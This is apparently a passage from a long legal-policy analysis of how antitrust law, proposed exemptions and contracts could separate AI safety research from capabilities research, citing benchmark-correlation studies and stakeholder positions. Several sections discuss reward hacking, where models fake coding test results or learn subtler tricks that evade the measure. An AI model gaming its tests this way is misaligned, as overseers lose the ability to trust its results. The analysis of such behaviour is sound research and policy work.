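- **Proposed exemption.** The partners would probably rely on the category for AI that can "substantially reduce" people's ability to oversee or evaluate it. A model that fakes its test results is harder to evaluate, but a court might not find the reduction substantial if the cheating happens only in coding exercises. The partners would then have to show that the higher scores were not one of their "other purposes".
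- **Forum's scope.** Reward hacking is a flaw that compromises a model's "intended functionality". All the Forum's examples involve attackers, however, and a training method is a cure, not a flaw. Members have reported sharing "enhanced safety protocols", so they may already exchange some cures.
- **NSF exclusions.** NSF's examples of undesirable behaviour include "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes reward hacking well. The doubt again comes from "primarily as a downstream effect", because the answer depends on which improvement causes the other.
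- **SB 53 list.** A model that cheats despite an explicit prohibition is arguably "evading the control" of its user. But the list covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a faked coding test is a long way from either.

Whether the method is in scope for the NSF is partly an empirical question. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains that the training score can rise while true performance gets worse, because the model learns shortcuts. On that account, removing the shortcuts comes first and better performance follows, so the method is in scope. But a model might also take fewer shortcuts because it has become good enough to succeed without them. The extra safety would then be a downstream effect of accuracy, so the method would be out of scope. To tell which explanation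 is right, researchers would have to compare how often models take shortcuts when they do the real task equally well. That is feasible for code, which researchers can check with reliable tests, but there is no agreed way to do it for counselling or fiction.

### How the kinds of definition compare

Whether a purpose-based definition covers dual-use work depends on how strict its purpose requirement is. The cooperative research Act requires only a technical purpose, so it covers all four projects that could improve the partners' products: the tests, the tool, the training method and the agents. The proposed exemption requires an exclusive purpose, so it is doubtful from the start that the tool, the training method and the agents qualify. For the tests, the dispute would be over how the companies use the results.

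The lists work best when a project's subject is a listed danger. The capability tests and the alignment agents qualify under the SB 53 list for this reason, regardless of how much they might teach the developers about improving their models. The lists work poorly for general methods, such as the interpretability tool and the cure for reward hacking.

NSF's exclusions allow more dual-use work than one might expect. The interpretability tool qualifies and the fix for reward hacking might, but sharing signs of attacks does not, even though it is one of the few things rivals already do together. A broader exclusion, covering anything that makes a model better at tasks in general, would rule out the fix and probably the tool. It would be simpler to apply, but it would also exclude some of the safety techniques that developers are most likely to use.

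### A clearer clause for reward hacking

The proposed exemption is the natural place for a redraft, since it is still only a bill. Its sponsors could add this paragraph after the definition of exclusive purpose:

> Exchanging information or assistance to develop a method that stops artificial intelligence from gaming the measure used to train or test it is an action for the exclusive purpose of mitigating the risk in paragraph (6)(D), even if the parties expect the method to improve performance. This applies only if the parties have first written down a test that compares how often models game the measure when they perform the intended task equally well. Training a product with a method that reduces gaming on that test is a use for a covered artificial intelligence security purpose.

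This wording covers the reward-hacking project. Two developers working on code would write down their test, then train one model with the method and one without it. They would compare versions of the two models that solve the same share of problems, and count how often each one fakes a result. The research would be protected once they had written the test, and using the method in products would be protected once it had passed. Because both protections depend on the test, a court would not need to decide what the product team had hoped to achieve.

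The main harm would be to competition. Two leading developers could improve their products together, and a customer or smaller rival could not sue over the collaboration even if the two had stopped competing to find better training methods. Only the Attorney General could challenge it, using a limited power to seek an injunction.

The clause also depends on a test that the developers write for themselves. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* counts one particular trick, and a model that had learned a subtler trick would look honest on the same measure. An independent evaluator could write a harder test, but this would slow the work. For counselling or creative writing, the parties would first have to agree on what counts as equal performance between two models.

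Finally, the clause helps with only one technique. Congress would need another paragraph for the interpretability tool and would have to keep adding to the list as methods changed. Developers would also have a reason to describe ordinary training improvements as fixes for reward hacking, since almost any better measure of success has fewer flaws for a model to exploit.

Congress could get an equally clear answer by excluding every method that raises task scores. That would protect competition better and need less drafting. But developers could then cooperate only on fixes that a company selling models would have little reason to use. The heavier penalty in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, for example, stopped the cheating but also removed most of what the model had gained from training.

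## Studies of whether safety research can be told apart from capabilities research

Any rule that keeps capability-enhancing work out of a safety partnership depends on whether people can recognise that work. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some compare models' scores on safety tests with their scores on general tests, to see whether the two kinds of test measure different things. They have found that many well-known safety tests mostly track general ability, but these comparisons do not measure what a particular technique does to a model. Others sort published papers into safety research and everything else. They have written usable sorting rules, but do not report how often two people applying them agree.

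### How Ren and colleagues compared safety with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether the models that do best on safety benchmarks are simply the most capable ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score models, and "safetywashing" is the researchers' word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method had five steps:

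1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They analysed 27 base models, which lack that training, separately.
2. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
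3. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. If *z*<sub>ij</sub> is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capability score is *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>i1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>i2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>12</sub>*z*<sub>i12</sub>. This single number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models.
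4. They adjusted each safety benchmark so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
5. They ranked the models by capability and again by safety, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

To judge whether a correlation was high, they compared it with the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which was 0.675. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

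| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
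| GCG attacks | It resists jailbreaks that a computer has generated | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Researchers use the question-answering benchmark QuALITY in experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of models whose work people cannot easily check. Because QuALITY scores tracked capability so closely, Ren and colleagues concluded that such experiments often amount to ordinary work on improving question answering.

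"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. It therefore proposed defining AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Under this definition, two developers could not call a project safety research merely because it raised a model's score on TruthfulQA, since a larger model would probably score higher too.

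The proposal has some appeal for lawyers because it replaces arguments about motive with a number. The researchers report that arguments about motive and meaning did poorly. People had equally plausible reasons to think that resistance to attacks is separate from general ability and that it is not, and each view was right about some benchmarks. Scores on older tests, which feed a model misleading or altered text, had correlations with capability of up to 0.82, while scores on jailbreak tests did not track capability.

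But it is unclear how the number would apply to several kinds of research that developers want to do together. The study left out interpretability because that field had no well-established benchmarks, so the results don't cover the joint laboratory's deception detector. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the study also left out tests that only diagnose whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

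Scores on the biological weapons test have a correlation of −0.88 with general capability, nearly as strong as QuALITY's 0.89, so the test ranks models much as a capability benchmark would, but in reverse order. Ren and colleagues regard it as safe from safetywashing because a developer cannot improve its score by building a more capable model. That is a good reason to give a developer credit for a better score, but not to assume that rivals can exchange scores freely, because each would learn roughly how capable the other's model was.

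### Objections and newer measurements

The 2024 figures describe models such as Llama 2 and Falcon, which developers have long since replaced. In the comments on the LessWrong summary, a reader called shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other. The reader added that someone who wanted a low correlation could get it by choosing suitable models. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations were not causal and depended on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that larger models will not solve.

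*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of models can change whether a safety benchmark appears to track capability. The study ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, has models read records of what agents did and say whether the behaviour was unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model judged correctly correlated at 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. An apparent conflict between two of the safety benchmarks also disappeared, as the correlation between them went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. Wang and colleagues, who are independent researchers, ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analysis exploratory. Still, two developers that picked seven models for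 a contractual test could easily get a result that testing more models would overturn.

The results also depend on the scoring rule. For the same 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records, instead of counting only the harmless ones. More seriously, a program that labels every record "unsafe" gets 0.69 on R-Judge's official score, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results. On AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, an agent that tries to carry out a harmful task and fails counts as safe, so a less capable agent can look safer even if it is just as likely to attempt harmful tasks.

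A larger study partly supports the 2024 findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After dropping eight benchmarks that could not rank the models reliably, they checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in a similar order.

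Safety benchmarks with the same label often did not correlate positively with one another. Correlations among tests of refusal, and among tests of bias, were frequently close to zero or negative. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other tests under the same label, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The team found the same broad patterns in models released before and after October 2024.

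Desai and colleagues use BBQ, a test of bias, as an example of how a test can carry the wrong label. In one question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

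A word such as "bias" covers several problems, so weak agreement between tests does not prove that they are bad. Test designers also do not always define such words precisely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews about 210 safety benchmarks and finds that only 38 percent ground their definitions in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Even if all members of a consortium agree that refusal is a safety property, "research that improves refusal" is still vague, because each member could choose a different test and reach a different conclusion about whether the project had worked.

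A single overall safety score would not solve this. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and concludes that the benchmarks measure three abilities. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variation, while three factors explained 77 percent. Both this study and Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise its model's refusal score by making the model less useful. A contract that allowed only safety gains without any gain in performance would easily allow such a change, but it might exclude a method that taught the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

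### Why correlation across models does not reveal what a technique does

A correlation of this kind compares different models, which vary in size, training data and age as well as in safety. The parties to a research contract need to know how adding a particular technique changes a single model. That effect can be the opposite of the correlation across models, as one of the measures in the 2024 study shows.

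A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it claims to be 80 percent sure. This matters for safety, because people need to know when to distrust an answer. One common measure, the Brier score, takes the gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), squares it and averages the result over all questions. Lower is better. For a simple right-or-wrong test, the score is the sum of two parts:

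> Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the confidence the model states, and *p* is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. The first part measures poor calibration, and the second shrinks as the model gets more accurate.

Suppose model A answers 80 percent of questions correctly but always claims to be certain. Its score is (0.8 − 1)² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Model B also always claims to be certain but answers 90 percent correctly, so its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. If researchers adjust model A to claim 80 percent confidence, the first term falls to zero and its score improves to 0.16.

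The adjustment did not change any answers, so model A is no better at the task. The overconfident model B still has the better Brier score, because accuracy varies so much from model to model. When Ren and colleagues compared chat models, the correlation between accuracy and the Brier score was 0.955. Under a rule based on that figure, the project to adjust model A would look like almost pure capabilities work. Ren and colleagues noted that the score can be suitable for comparing methods on one model. For comparisons between models, they recommended a measure that leaves out the score's second part, and that measure's correlation with accuracy was only 0.20.

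A low correlation between safety benchmark scores and general capabilities can hide capability gains from safety research. In 2024, more capable models were not generally better at resisting jailbreaks, but training against jailbreaks may improve a model's general performance. A jailbreak benchmark would not detect this gain because it only measures resistance.

A law that used separability as a lasting definition of safety research could also stop covering a subject because research on it had succeeded. *Safetywashing* expresses the hope that researchers will find training methods that make safety improve along with capability, so that future models become safer by default. If they do, that kind of safety will become more correlated with capability. A statute that covered only uncorrelated subjects would then exclude it, and developers would lose protection for improving the methods that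 worked.

### How three teams sorted published research

Sorting papers is closer to what a lawyer or research director would have to do, which is to classify individual projects. The table compares three attempts. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines which kinds of safety research the leading developers neglect. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in research, needed a rule that a computer could apply to a huge number of articles. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews the academic literature to show that the field is about much more than human extinction.

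| | Delaney and colleagues | ETO | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion rule | Technical research towards AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accidents | Research focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal harmful side effects, in real use | AI research with a stated need for safe AI and lessons beyond one narrow application |
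| Sample | 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, January 2022 to July 2024 | English-language AI articles in a large academic database | 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers, from searches completed in November 2023 |
| Who decided | The researchers, mostly from titles and abstracts | A classifier that imitates decisions by expert staff | The researchers, after reading the full papers |
| General improvements in performance | No separate exclusion | Normally excluded | No separate exclusion |

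ETO's definition would be far too broad without its list of exclusions, because a more accurate system is also better at doing what it is meant to do. Its analysts therefore ruled out work that improves the accuracy or efficiency of AI in general, such as an architecture that needs less training data. They accept that accuracy is relevant to safety, but require a direct connection. A paper is also less likely to qualify if it presents higher benchmark scores as the main evidence of its value. ETO's approach is similar to NSF's exclusion for safety gained through better performance, and it shows that a research organisation can apply such a rule on a large scale.

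ETO tells readers to treat its totals as estimates and says that there is room for reasonable disagreement. Its staff revised the definition several times while labelling articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules, such as keyword searches, and kept those with at least 74 percent precision, so up to about a quarter of the labels a rule assigned could be wrong. They used these rules to train the final classifier, whose error rate may be different. An error rate that is acceptable in a chart of research trends would be hard to accept in a contract, where one wrong decision could give a rival a valuable training method.

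Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh first searched broadly for AI papers that contained words starting with "safe", "robust" or "align", along with terms for stages in a system's life. They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following references from influential work. After screening, they kept 383, about one in seven, so the keywords alone would have been a very loose definition of safety research.

Their screening depended partly on authors' stated motivation, so it resembles a purpose clause. The largest group of papers they kept dealt with noise and unusual data, including low accuracy in classification. Much of that work would also improve a commercial product. ETO might exclude some of it as general performance research, while Delaney and colleagues would probably have left out many papers with no connection to a large-scale risk.

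The number of papers counted as safety research can depend heavily on a single category. Delaney and colleagues put 31 of the 80 papers in their study, or 39 percent, under "enhancing human feedback", which includes methods for training models on people's preferences and for supervising models on hard tasks. Those are two of the areas in which Ren and colleagues found the closest links to capability. Excluding the whole category on that basis would leave 49 papers. Of those, 19 were about interpretability, for which the 2024 measurements included no test.

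The count also changed when Delaney and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their study, because errors in their code had excluded some relevant papers. They assigned each paper to only one category, even when several fitted. In a footnote, they wrote that there is "no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research".

In describing their methods, none of the three teams reports how often people who classified the same papers independently agreed. Delaney and colleagues used a language model to check their categories and changed some of them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their labelling introduced some bias, but expect the effect to be minimal because they reviewed so many papers. A large sample reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of any habit the reviewers share, such as counting every paper on robustness as safety research.

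This is the most important gap in the evidence for a legal definition. If two informed reviewers often disagree about finished papers, two companies with money at stake are likely to disagree more often about projects that have not started. Published research may also leave out the hardest cases. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to keep research secret if it makes their systems both safer and more capable, because publishing it would help competitors.

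Authors can also influence these classifications, since reviewers and computers rely heavily on how authors describe their papers. Ren and colleagues complain that research by a safety team often counts as safety research by default, and that applicants have an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety to win grants. Two rivals writing a project plan for their lawyers would face the same temptation.

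### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The largest category in the company study grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that moved from safety research into products. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Delaney and colleagues say that researchers first developed the technique for safety but that it also makes models more helpful to users.

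Raters dislike offensive answers, so the model gives fewer of them, which protects the public and the company's reputation. Raters also like answers that solve their problems. *Safetywashing* includes critics' argument that "alignment with human preferences" has therefore come to mean alignment with the preferences of business customers, who want good code and summaries.

It is harder to say how much the technique increased capability. The high correlation for MT-Bench, which measures whether people would like a model's answers, does not show this. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 even among base models, so more capable models give more likeable answers even without chat training. They also calculated capability scores separately for base and chat models, so their figures do not measure what the training added. Calibration error was 11.5 percent higher on average in chat models.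 If the training was responsible, it improved one safety property while worsening another.

Part of the disagreement is about what "capability" means. A model may already be able to answer a question but give irrelevant replies until it is trained on human feedback. Under a narrow definition, this training only makes an existing skill easier to use. A broader definition, which is the one that matters to a competitor, counts it as a capability gain because the product is now better at tasks in general. A contract would have to choose one definition, and the broader one is safer for partners who want to avoid speeding up commercial development.

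This case is a serious objection to judging a project only when it begins. Two developers who agreed to study human feedback for safety reasons could have described their purpose honestly and still ended up with a valuable commercial technique. One case cannot show how often this happens, and none of these studies followed a group of safety techniques over time to count how many later improved products. Research on human feedback was still safety research, since it did reduce harmful answers.

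### Degrees of risk and the choice of a concept

Some researchers compare the risks of cooperation in different areas instead of drawing a single line between safety and capabilities research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of technical safety against four risks of cooperation between countries such as the United States and China, including the risk that it will advance harmful capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers involve national security information that could leak to the other side.

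Such a test may be safety research on any definition and still be unsuitable for sharing, which the debate about scope can obscure. Companies could similarly assess the risk to commercial secrets before exchanging anything. They could not just adopt the ratings for countries, because a research area that poses little danger to national security may still reveal a lot about a rival's next product. Ratings of whole areas also miss large differences between projects. For example, an interpretability study of a small public model reveals much less than one of an unreleased model.

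The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini separate two more basic questions in the title of their paper, *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025). The sorting studies mostly address the first, by looking at what researchers publish and how they describe it, but contract drafters have to answer the second. They may reasonably exclude research on bias from a partnership on biological weapons, even though ETO includes it in the field, or exclude a dual-use technique that everyone calls safety research.

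Better measurement cannot by itself define safety research. Researchers might find that a method raises general performance by three points, but whether that is too much depends on why the parties wanted a limit. A regulator worried about an AI race might choose a different limit from a customer worried about competition.

### Tests that a contract could use

The correlation studies could support a contract term stating that a higher score on a benchmark closely correlated with capability does not, by itself, show that a project improved safety. They do not support admitting or rejecting projects based on their benchmarks' correlation with capability, because that correlation changes with the models and the scoring method and does not measure the effect of a technique.

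A better test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the new method and one without, using the same data and computing power. The partners would measure the safety property they cared about and performance on a fixed set of general tasks. The method would pass if safety improved while the general scores stayed almost the same. The clause on reward hacking proposed for the federal exemption uses a related comparison, but it allows general performance to improve.

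The contract should set the largest acceptable gain in advance and require enough repeated runs to rule out a larger one. Suppose the limit is two points. If the runs show that the true gain is very likely between −0.5 and 1.5 points, the method passes. If the plausible range is −3 to 4 points, the partners have not shown that the gain is within the limit, even if the average is close to zero. Without this requirement, a company could pass by running an experiment too small to detect a gain.

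*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, recommends stating what a score is supposed to mean, which population it covers, how the test will run and what decision will depend on it. A research contract that followed this advice would name the models, the benchmarks, the evaluator and the consequences of failure. An independent evaluator should keep some of the test questions secret so that the partners cannot train for them. The contract should also say how often to replace old benchmarks.

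This test has two weaknesses. The partners can run it only after they have developed the method, when their engineers already know how it works, so it is better suited to deciding whether to continue a project or share more results than whether to begin. It can also miss indirect gains. If the deception detector revealed a cheaper way to train models, a comparison of finished models with equal computing power might not show it unless the researchers then used it. The partners could also measure how much computing power each version needs to reach the same score, but they could not test for every possible discovery.

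Before signing, the partners could test how well their wording works for decisions made at the start of a project. They might give reviewers from each company and some outsiders 50 descriptions of past projects to classify independently. The set should include some dual-use techniques, among them human feedback, described as it looked when the research began.

The percentage of agreement would be misleading if most of the projects were easy to classify. If two reviewers each labelled 90 percent of projects "safety" at random, they would still agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the reviewers agreed on 91 percent of the projects, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement on chance. The partners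 could then find the descriptions that caused the disagreements and either rewrite the clause or name the doubtful techniques in it.

Both tests are easier to use in a contract than in a statute. Two companies can agree on particular models and an evaluator, and change them every year, but Congress would have to write a test for developers and techniques that do not exist yet. A statute could instead require developers to choose a test and an independent evaluator before they start, so a court would only have to check whether they followed the procedure they chose.

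## What developers, enforcers and critics say about the need for a legal definition

Developers, former enforcers and antitrust lawyers mostly agree that rivals may lawfully share some information about AI dangers. They disagree about whether the law is clear enough for companies to act on, and about whether Congress should ever protect an agreement to slow AI development. Many of them have something to gain or lose from the answers.

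### What supporters want the law to protect

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Anthropic would benefit directly from the waiver. In 2023 the company had asked only that regulators explain which safety coordination existing law permits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, quotes the 2023 request in its comment to the antitrust agencies.

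Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, also asked only for guidance. He told a House subcommittee on 4 June that companies needed to know which security-related information they may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He said he would not lobby for particular measures, and the Forum has a policy against lobbying, but the companies that fund it would benefit from the guidance. His opening statement covered the subject in only part of one sentence (Hendrix, 2026, transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

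The other main supporters do not build AI models, but they have commitments of their own. The Law Reform Institute's writers advised the sponsors of the federal bill, so they are partly defending their own work. Felstead is a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk. The Competitive Enterprise Institute hopes industry cooperation will reduce the need for "heavy-handed regulation".

| Proposal | Legal form | Protected work | Coordinated delay |
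|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2026 | Waiver | "Certain kinds of safety conversations" | Unclear |
| Meserole, 2026 | Agency guidance | Sharing security-related information, especially about adversarial distillation | Not mentioned |
| Law Reform Institute draft, 2025 | Exemption | Exchanging information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk" | Not expressly covered |
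| Felstead, 2025 and 2026 | Amended research statute, new exemption or agency guidance | Good-faith safety research and exchange of information about risks | Covered if linked to a specific danger, limited in time and open to review |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026 | Safe harbour in agency guidelines | Collaboration on cybersecurity and on safety problems "like model drift and hallucinations" | Excluded if it is a bare agreement on output |

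None of these proposals excludes work that makes models more capable, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's would plainly include some. Hallucinations are facts that a model invents, and model drift is a gradual change in a system's performance. Rivals who solved either problem together would have better products to sell. The institute also quotes a description of AI safety as the question of whether a system will "behave as intended", which could cover almost any repair to a faulty product.

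The group adopts the limits proposed by Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC. He would deny protection to bare agreements on price, output, wages or customers, to restraints unrelated to a project's legitimate aims, and to unnecessary exchanges of competitively sensitive information. He would also exclude rules that shut others out without a technical or investment-based reason. These limits protect competition. Abbott has no reason to add a limit on capabilities, because he thinks research and development in general is the strongest case for new safe harbours.

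Meserole's request is narrower and centres on distillation, which he describes as a security risk when someone does it at industrial scale and outside the provider's terms of service. But each developer writes its own terms, so it could widen this category by changing them. Guidance would need a test that does not depend on those terms, such as whether someone used false identities to get around a block.

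The scope of Amodei's waiver is the least clear. PYMNTS describes it as a way for competitors to coordinate on safety measures, which could go well beyond talking. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Other companies may have asked for more than Amodei did, or "narrow" and "broad" may describe the same request. A waiver for conversations about slowing down would not necessarily protect an agreement reached in those conversations.

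Felstead defines protected delay much more carefully than protected research. He suggests amending the 1993 statute on joint ventures to allow a pause "demonstrably linked" to reducing a risk, such as a newly found vulnerability or an emerging dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and reviewable. The pending federal bill requires only a confidential notice and sets no time limit, so his proposal would give customers a much better chance of noticing a pause that had become a cartel.

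Several others asked the agencies for guidance on AI risks, including RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, according to Just Security. But they did not necessarily share a definition. Guidance limited to stolen models would permit very different research from guidance that also covered hallucinations.

### Why others think existing law is enough

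Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, says that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Mondaq also quotes him as saying that AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. His first point is legally correct for most joint testing and exchanges of warnings, but it does not much help a company that wants to know in advance whether a court will consider its project legitimate.

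Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, argues that existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and contain no exception for AI. On her view, a developer whose model is too dangerous to sell should hold it back, whatever its rivals do. This is a strong answer to a company that presents a cartel as the only alternative to recklessness, but a weaker one where no company can solve the problem alone, as when someone blocked from copying one developer's model moves on to another's.

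Both former officials argued for stronger antitrust enforcement while in office, and an exemption would weaken the laws they enforced. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the Antitrust Division, has a more immediate interest in keeping his department's discretion. His offer to meet any leading laboratory with a concern requires little of the department and leaves it free to sue. A new head could take a different view, and in July President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

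OpenAI's position is more surprising, since an exemption would protect it too. Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. NDTV Profit reports that he compared this to airlines helping each other on safety. The comparison works for accident reports but much less well for coordinated delay, because airlines can share what they know about a faulty part without agreeing on when to open new routes.

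Lehane's statement is also weak evidence that the law is clear. A company could hardly announce that it needed a waiver for talks it was already holding with rivals, because a plaintiff would quote the announcement in court. Lehane spoke only about coordination on safety, so OpenAI may still want protection if the talks turn to release dates.

### Fear of lawsuits or lack of will

Supporters of an exemption say that antitrust law stops companies from cooperating when they otherwise would. Their best evidence is testimony by Meserole, which Just Security quotes. He said that Forum members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. He also testified that U.S. models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped to cut this lead to between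 four and six months. If he is right, the companies had a strong commercial reason to act together and still held back.

This is consistent with the Hindustan Times report that three members were exchanging signs of copying, as long as they did not plan a joint response, which could look like a boycott. The companies' caution may therefore reflect a fairly accurate reading of the law. Guidance could reassure them about detecting copying, but it would not make a boycott lawful.

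Most of the other evidence about cautious company lawyers is second-hand. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers in off-the-record discussions, but it names no employee, lawyer or abandoned project. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" were unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of rival companies. The prediction is plausible, since these lawyers' job is to avoid lawsuits, but it doesn't document any decision they made.

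These reports do not establish that antitrust fears prevent cooperation, because an executive who dislikes a rival or does not want to reveal a technique could cite legal risk instead. Just Security, which calls antitrust fears a central factor, accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Nobody appears to have measured how much each factor matters.

The companies' conduct suggests that fear of liability hinders some joint projects more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, and six companies signed the Forum's agreement to share information. Anthropic also gave companies including Google and Microsoft early access to its Mythos model for defensive security work, although the Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that some antitrust experts thought this coalition risked violating the Sherman Act. Fear of liability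 did not stop these projects, though it may have made them smaller. It is a more plausible reason for the absence of joint measures against copying, which the companies had strong commercial reasons to want.

Sceptics reply that companies with a real legal worry can ask the Justice Department for a review. The review is slow, which explains why nobody uses it for urgent flaws, but not why nobody has used it for a standing arrangement against copying, which companies have wanted since at least early 2026. If a developer published a detailed request and the Department refused to answer, supporters of a legal definition would have much better evidence than anonymous remarks.

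### Whether courts may weigh safety

An exemption matters most if courts cannot count safety as a justification. The main precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a potential client until the client had chosen one of them, so clients could not compare prices. When the government sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to bid low and then do inferior work, endangering the public.

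In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence without deciding whether bidding made buildings less safe. It held that courts applying the rule of reason consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. A defendant may not argue that competition itself is harmful, even in a trade where mistakes can kill, because Congress chose competition when it passed the Sherman Act.

Developers who agreed to delay their models because competition makes everyone hurry would be making almost the same argument as the engineers. They could point out that the engineers' ban covered every project, large or small, while their own pause would apply only after a model failed a test, which might make the restraint look more reasonable. But the Court objected mainly to the kind of justification the engineers offered, so a narrower restraint with the same justification would still be at legal risk.

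The case threatens exchanges of warnings much less. A plaintiff has to show harm to competition before the developers have to justify anything, and two companies that tell each other about a jailbreak have not restricted what either of them sells. If they don't discuss prices or release plans, a court may never have to weigh safety. Kanter's view is persuasive for this kind of work, while Just Security's warning that public safety arguments "do not fare well" is more relevant to delay.

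Joint research that does restrict competition is harder to justify. The argument that a safer model is a better product works when the safety protects the customer. A business will pay more for an agent that does not delete its files. But it gains little when a model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, because the benefit goes to the public. Protection against the dangers that worry safety researchers most is therefore often the hardest to present as an improvement for the buyer.

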